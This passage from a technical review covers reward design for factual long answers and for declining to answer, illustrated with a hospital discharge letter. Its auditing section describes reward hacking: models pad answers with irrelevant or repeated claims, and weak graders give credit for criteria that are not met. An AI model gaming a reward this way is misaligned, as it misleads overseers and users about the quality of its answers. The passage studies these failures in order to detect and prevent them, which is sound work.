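*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called *dual-fact alignment*, which also rewards both precision and coverage but builds its checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and keeps those that are supported, important and not duplicates. The checklist therefore contains only facts the model has already stated.

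During training, each fact on the list is *consistent* with the answer, *contradicted* by it or *missing* from it. If the numbers of these are $N_c$, $N_x$ and $N_m$, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m}\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x}$$

A third reward comes from a small model trained to estimate whether a claim is true. It covers the claims that the checklist doesn't mention. The weights of these three rewards add up to 1, and smaller terms cover general quality, length and format. None of this requires a web search during training.

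The ten facts in the hospital letter show why the third reward is necessary. B states nine of them and contradicts the tenth, so its recall and checklist precision are both 0.9. C has a recall of 0.8 and a checklist precision of 1.0. If recall has a weight of one third and precision two thirds, B scores 0.90 and C scores 0.93. The gap is small because neither measure covers B's claims about sunlight and fever. The truth model would probably accept the claim about sunlight, so a developer working from a source would need to replace that model with a check against the letter. The checklist would also need to come from the letter, because a list of facts that the model could produce from memory might not include anything about this patient.

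Li and colleagues report that their method gave the best balance across several tests, while training on FActScore's precision measure consistently reduced recall. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reward for precision increased the number of supported facts. The two groups used different base models and formulas, including the $T+1$ term, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Researchers therefore have to test each time whether rewarding precision alone makes a model say less.

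### Choosing the weights

A sensible starting point is to decide how the reward should rank a few fixed answers, then compute the scores before training anything. The test answers should include attempts to cheat. The next table uses D, the corrected summary with all ten facts, and two padded versions of C. One adds twelve supported but irrelevant details, and the other states each of C's claims twice:

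| Answer | $\frac{F}{T+1}+0.01\log(1+F)$ | $F_{0.5}$, all supported claims | $F_{0.5}$, only relevant, unrepeated claims count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant fact | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C with twelve irrelevant details | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| C with every claim repeated | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

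Without its relevance term, the three-part reward ranks both padded summaries above D. A relevance bonus of 0.1 would put D first, but only if the judge recognised the padding. The ordinary $F_{0.5}$ ranks D first but does not reward the model for removing padding from C. The score in the last column does, in much the same way as FORK. That score may be too strict for a discharge letter, where an extra supported detail wastes a few seconds but an invented one could cause harm. The developer could therefore count each irrelevant claim as a fraction of an error.

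The way the parts combine matters as much as their weights. Ryu and colleagues tried several combinations on their medical questions:

| Combination of precision and coverage | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2 | 55.3 |
| $F_1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| $F_{1.25}$ | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| $F_2$ | 35.5 | 43.6 |

With the simple average, the model made up for low coverage with high precision. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.25 increased coverage by 3.3 points and reduced precision by 4.2 points. Raising it to 2 reduced precision by another 5.4 points without increasing coverage further, so giving one measure more weight doesn't guarantee that it will improve.

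The weights in a weighted sum can also be misleading, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers to one prompt have precision between 0.70 and 0.80 and between 30 and 40 supported claims, and the judge prefers two of them to the base model's answer. In Chen and colleagues' reward with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, precision and relevance each change the reward by up to about 0.1 from one answer to another, while detail changes it by less than 0.003. The developer should measure these differences on a sample of the model's answers and adjust any weight that makes its term dominate the others or have almost no effect.

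The developer then does several short training runs, changing one weight at a time and leaving out a term in some of them. Each run should start from the same model, and the developer should repeat the most promising settings to see how much of the difference is due to chance. The developer can then score held-out answers using the penalties chosen for the task and keep the setting that scores best. The developer can't compare settings by their training reward, because changing the weights changes the reward's scale.

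### Auditing for reward hacking

During training, a second judge should score saved versions of the model on prompts held out from training. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models as judges. They took the criteria that the training grader had begun to mark as met since the last saved version, and defined the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these that all three judges rejected. On medical questions, the rate rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a more accurate grader.

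With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising until about the end of training, even though the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure stopped improving at around the same time as the stronger judges' scores. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, though it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

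Among the disputed criteria, graders wrongly gave credit in 53,447 cases. In 36.0% of these, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the grader accepted something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score given when the required information or action is absent, and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks for it. For the hospital letter, a grader might accept "she needs follow-up tests" as a mention of the kidney blood test due within a week. It would be safer to have separate criteria for the test and its deadline, and to require the grader to quote the words that meet each one.

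A more accurate grader won't help if the reward is incomplete, as it was in Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiment. The audit also needs judges who see the source and both models' answers, but not the rubric or the reward. They should include people who know the subject, because automatic judges may miss the same problems. For each saved version, the developer can compare the judges' preferences with precision, coverage, the number of claims and the length of the answers. If the reward and the number of supported claims rise while coverage of the relevant facts stays flat, the model is probably padding its answers.

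Reading the twenty or so answers with the highest rewards also helps, since a successful hack should be among them. When the developer finds one, they should add it to the fixed test answers and change the reward until the hack ranks below an honest answer. Training can then resume from a version of the model saved before the hack appeared.

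## Rewarding a model for declining when the source is silent

The rewards for long answers are designed for questions that the letter answers. If the family doctor asks what dose of apixaban the patient takes, and the letter names the drug but not the dose, the model should say that the dose isn't in the letter. Whether it learns to do this in training depends on the reward it gets for declining.

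Let a correct answer score 1, declining score $d$ and a wrong answer score $-k$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering is worth $p-k(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only when

$$p>\frac{d+k}{1+k}$$

| Correct answer | Declining | Wrong answer | Answering pays when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

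Most tests use the scoring in the first row, where a guess can gain a point but never lose one. If declining scores zero, a confidence threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $k=t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is 3 for $t=0.75$. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ from answering, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$, so it should answer. This applies the inclusion rule for claims to a whole answer.

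### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. It also argues that later training preserves these errors because developers optimise models for tests that give no credit for declining to answer.

The first part of the argument compares writing with an easier task, which is telling valid outputs from plausible errors. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of errors. A classifier sees a mixture, half of it training text and half random errors, and has to sort one from the other. Any language model can do this job if it accepts whatever it would write with a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

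$$\text{rate of written errors}\;\ge\;2\times\text{classifier's error rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the share of training text above that cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid text. If the classifier accepts $n$ errors, they add $n/(2|E|)$ to its error rate, because random errors make up half of the mixture. The model writes each of them with a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $n/|E|$ of its output. Twice the contribution from rejecting valid text is the share of training text below the cut-off, which differs from the share of the model's output below the cut-off by $\delta$. Valid outputs below the cut-off make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each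 has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

If somebody's birthday never appears in the training data, no classifier can do better than chance on it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The bound then puts the error rate close to 1 if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

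This does not make errors inevitable in a finished model. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes none, but its $\delta$ is large because its output looks nothing like the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its cross-entropy loss just by rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off.

The theorem also covers prompts, including questions about a document, but it implies little about such questions. A model can't learn a birthday that is missing from its training data, but anyone who reads the letter can see whether it gives a dose. A good classifier could therefore make almost no mistakes on these questions, which would put the bound close to zero. The argument about grading matters more when a model works from a source.

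Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four others, and points out that reinforcement learning on school mathematics uses this scoring too, with zero for any response that lacks the right number. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a threshold and its penalty in every prompt. (They give the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 0.67.)

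A model can't apply a threshold more accurately than it can estimate $p$, which limits what better scoring can achieve. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and argues that better scoring can't help, because a model has no means of detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer. That claim is too strong, since studies reviewed by Yona and colleagues found that models' confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to some extent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to decline them.

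Another criticism, from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them in an experiment. A list of benchmarks shows what developers are likely to optimise for, but it can't show how many errors this caused. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is. They would prefer penalties that reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a shared benchmark. Setting such penalties is more practical for someone building a single system for discharge letters, who can estimate the harm of an invented dose and set $t$ accordingly.

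### What reasoning training does to declining

If every training problem has an answer and declining earns no reward, training does nothing to preserve any tendency the model had to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or no known answer. Others came with a context that lacked a necessary detail, which is closest to a silent source. The study counted caveats and partial answers as declining, along with "I don't know". A small Llama model judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

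The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. This happened even in mathematics, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable problems. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail.

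Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers make models favour definite ones. But both reasoning models were trained to imitate other models' written reasoning, so a reward could have affected them only indirectly. Tulu 3's training stages provide more direct evidence. The model declined less often after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO had improved declining for most kinds of question, but not for those with missing context, where it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. If so, ordinary supervised fine-tuning can make a model worse at declining when context is missing, which is the case that matters for a discharge letter, before any reward is involved.

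A system prompt that described when to decline helped both kinds of model without significantly increasing unnecessary declining. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix how models reason about uncertainty. All of these models are now old. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also found that reasoning models decline less readily. Others have since used the unanswerable mathematics problems released with the paper to try to reverse this effect.

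### A small reward for declining

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, mixed those problems into the training of two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable, and the other short questions came from TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer, and −0.2 for an answer in the wrong format.

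This reward still favours any guess with a better than 10% chance of being right. With a 20% chance, guessing is worth twice as much as declining. Even so, the models gave far fewer wrong answers after training:

| Result (%) | MiMo before → after | Qwen before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, right | 36.5 → 45.9 | 33.7 → 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5 → 27.9 | 65.9 → 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, right | 1.9 → 2.2 | 2.7 → 1.8 |
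| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1 → 14.2 | 70.6 → 13.0 |
| Unanswerable mathematics, declined | 40.6 → 84.4 | 5.5 → 74.2 |

The original models guessed even when they had almost no chance of being right, so a threshold as low as 10% stopped many of their guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, only 12–13% of the answers that the trained models still gave were correct. That is about what one would expect from models that answer whenever their chance of being right is slightly above 10%, although the match could be a coincidence.

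Such models would be unsafe where errors have serious consequences. With the penalty of 3 for $t=0.75$, the trained MiMo would score $45.9-3\times27.9=-37.8$ per 100 TriviaQA questions. That is much better than −148 before training, but worse than the zero it would get for declining everything. Raising the reward for declining should help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate values reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

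Wang and colleagues found that the models learned to decline quickly. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while most of the gain in accuracy came later. GRPO may be part of the reason, because some versions divide each answer's advantage by the group's standard deviation. If seven of a group's eight answers are wrong and the eighth declines, the refusal's advantage before this division is 0.0875, compared with 0.875 for a correct answer in its place. After the division, both are 2.65, so a lone refusal is reinforced as strongly as a lone correct answer.

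The same arithmetic can leave a model stuck declining every question. Once it always declines, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors.

Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for declining if it never declines. This may explain a discouraging result in Wang and colleagues' paper. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they tested it without that instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend always including the instruction in the system prompt. Another option would be to fine-tune the model first on some examples of declining without the instruction, so that it sometimes declines before reinforcement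 learning begins.

### Long answers and silent documents

Wang and colleagues also trained the models on long answers, some of them based on documents. An answer earned 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, with deductions of up to 0.2 for giving little information and 0.2 for faulty formatting. They tested the models on the public FACTS Grounding prompts:

| Answers from documents | MiMo before → after | Qwen before → after |
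|---|---|---|
| With no unsupported claim (%) | 35.0 → 79.4 | 47.1 → 79.4 |
| Claims per answer | 14.2 → 5.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Supported claims per answer | 12.1 → 5.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

(The last row multiplies the number of claims by the share that had support.)

The answers became more reliable mainly by becoming shorter, and MiMo's answers lost more than half of their supported claims. All-or-nothing scoring favours short answers, as it does in FACTS Grounding. If each claim has an 85% chance of being supported, 44% of answers with five claims earn the reward, but only 10% of answers with 14 claims do. The short answer therefore earns more on average, even after the full deduction of 0.2.

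Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers detailed. A bonus for answers more informative than the original model's didn't increase the number of claims. A reward for matching the original model's number of claims increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

The scoring also inflates the results of models that decline. In the long tests, an answer with no claims counted as fully correct. Wang and colleagues estimate that the trained Qwen refused about 30% of the requests for biographies in FActScore. The model made no errors on 44.2% of the requests, up from 5.0%, so refusals could account for most of that figure. But it also made more supported claims per biography, up from 4.8 to 6.1.

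These results don't show how the models behave when a document doesn't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues had another model write the questions for their training documents, and instructed it to ask only what the text could fully answer. The models therefore learned to decline by training on mathematics and trivia questions, and their training included no documents that lacked the answer.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

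Kalai and colleagues' proposal relies on models acting on a threshold that they read in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the scoring rule from a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper. Under this rule, declining earns $t$, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average percentage of 500 trivia questions that the models declined:

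| Prompt | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

A model that followed the rule would decline more as $t$ rose. The added line had a very large effect, but the threshold had almost none, and without the line models declined slightly less as $t$ rose. Models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This happened with between 1% and 40% of the questions, depending on the model.

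The models might not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased how often they declined by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

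Some larger models do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B took account of both its confidence and the threshold, but a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only 0.66 points in the threshold, which made it too cautious. Moon also describes the case study in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 version, in which four leading models declined more often as $t$ rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than they would have by declining every question. A prompt can therefore make such models more cautious, but the threshold it states doesn't reliably control when they decline.

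A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimate of $p$, and kept the answer only if the estimate was above $t$. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, this kept 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were correct. The method depends on suitable labels. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question. For a discharge letter, the labels should record whether the letter supports each answer.

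### Training on stated thresholds

Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to obey the threshold. The training examples answered a question only if the model's estimated chance of being right was above the stated value. One version saw thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the other saw 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This is how many of the test questions they answered:

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds (%) | Trained on four thresholds (%) |
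|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5, so it hadn't learned what the threshold meant. The second answered fewer as the threshold rose, including at values it hadn't seen in training, and made inconsistent decisions on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first. Varying the thresholds seems to help, but Moon ran the second version only once, and it also had 50% more training examples.

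Neither version clearly scored better at the 0.75 threshold than declining every question would. Both were also fragile, answering about 93% of questions at that threshold when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. Training at two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 0.75 without having been trained at that threshold, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

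Like the small model that Gong and colleagues trained to write biographies, these models learned to treat the number as a rough signal to be more or less careful. Moon cites earlier work in which a single model trained on many penalties responded to them only weakly. In the same work, separate models each trained on one penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high. A developer who needs only one threshold is probably better off building it into the reward and leaving the number out of the prompt.

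All of Moon's experiments used short questions that models answered from memory. A threshold might work better when the model can check its answer against a document, but that needs a separate test.

### Detecting unnecessary declining

Kirichenko and colleagues also included answerable questions to catch models that decline too often. For three of their datasets, they paired each original mathematics or science problem with a copy that left out the text before the question.

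Removing all of the context makes the gap obvious, though. A letter that lacks the answer usually looks complete, and may even contain something similar to the answer, such as the dose of another drug. A harder and more realistic test removes only the apixaban dose from a copy of the letter. Someone should then check that the dose doesn't appear elsewhere in the letter and can't be inferred from the rest of it.

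The two versions also separate missing information from a failure to use what is there:

| Letter with the dose | Letter without the dose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Declines | The model relies on the letter |
| Right answer | Same answer | It is using memory or a common dose |
| Declines | Declines | It is too cautious, or didn't find the dose |
| Wrong answer | Declines | It misread the letter |
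| Wrong answer | Invents a dose | It is guessing in both cases |

To tell whether the model is too cautious or failed to find the dose, the developer can repeat the question with only the relevant paragraph. If the model then answers, it needs to get better at finding information in long letters, and a smaller penalty for errors would only encourage it to guess.

Suppose two models answer 100 such pairs:

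| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| With the dose: right / wrong / declined | 90 / 4 / 6 | 60 / 2 / 38 |
| Without the dose: invented / declined | 30 / 70 | 5 / 95 |
| Score with no penalty | 90 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −12 | 39 |

X gives too many doses that aren't in the letter. Y is the better choice when errors have serious consequences, but it still omits 38 doses that are in the letter, which is too many. The combined score doesn't show these omissions.

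Matched letters can also improve the reward. When the developer knows that the dose is missing, declining is the correct response and can earn 1, while declining with the dose present earns 0. Suppose the model thinks the dose is in the letter with probability $s$ and would copy it correctly if it were. Answering is worth $s-k(1-s)$ and declining is worth $1-s$, so answering pays when

$$s>\frac{1+k}{2+k}$$

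Even with no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0.5 instead of zero. A penalty of 8 raises it to 0.9, the level chosen for the clinical letter. The training set needs enough letters that contain the answer and enough that don't. If most don't, a model could get nearly the maximum reward by always declining.

When the source has only part of the answer to a question, such as one about the name and dose of the blood thinner, scoring each part separately is better. The model then earns credit both for naming apixaban and for saying that the letter gives no dose.
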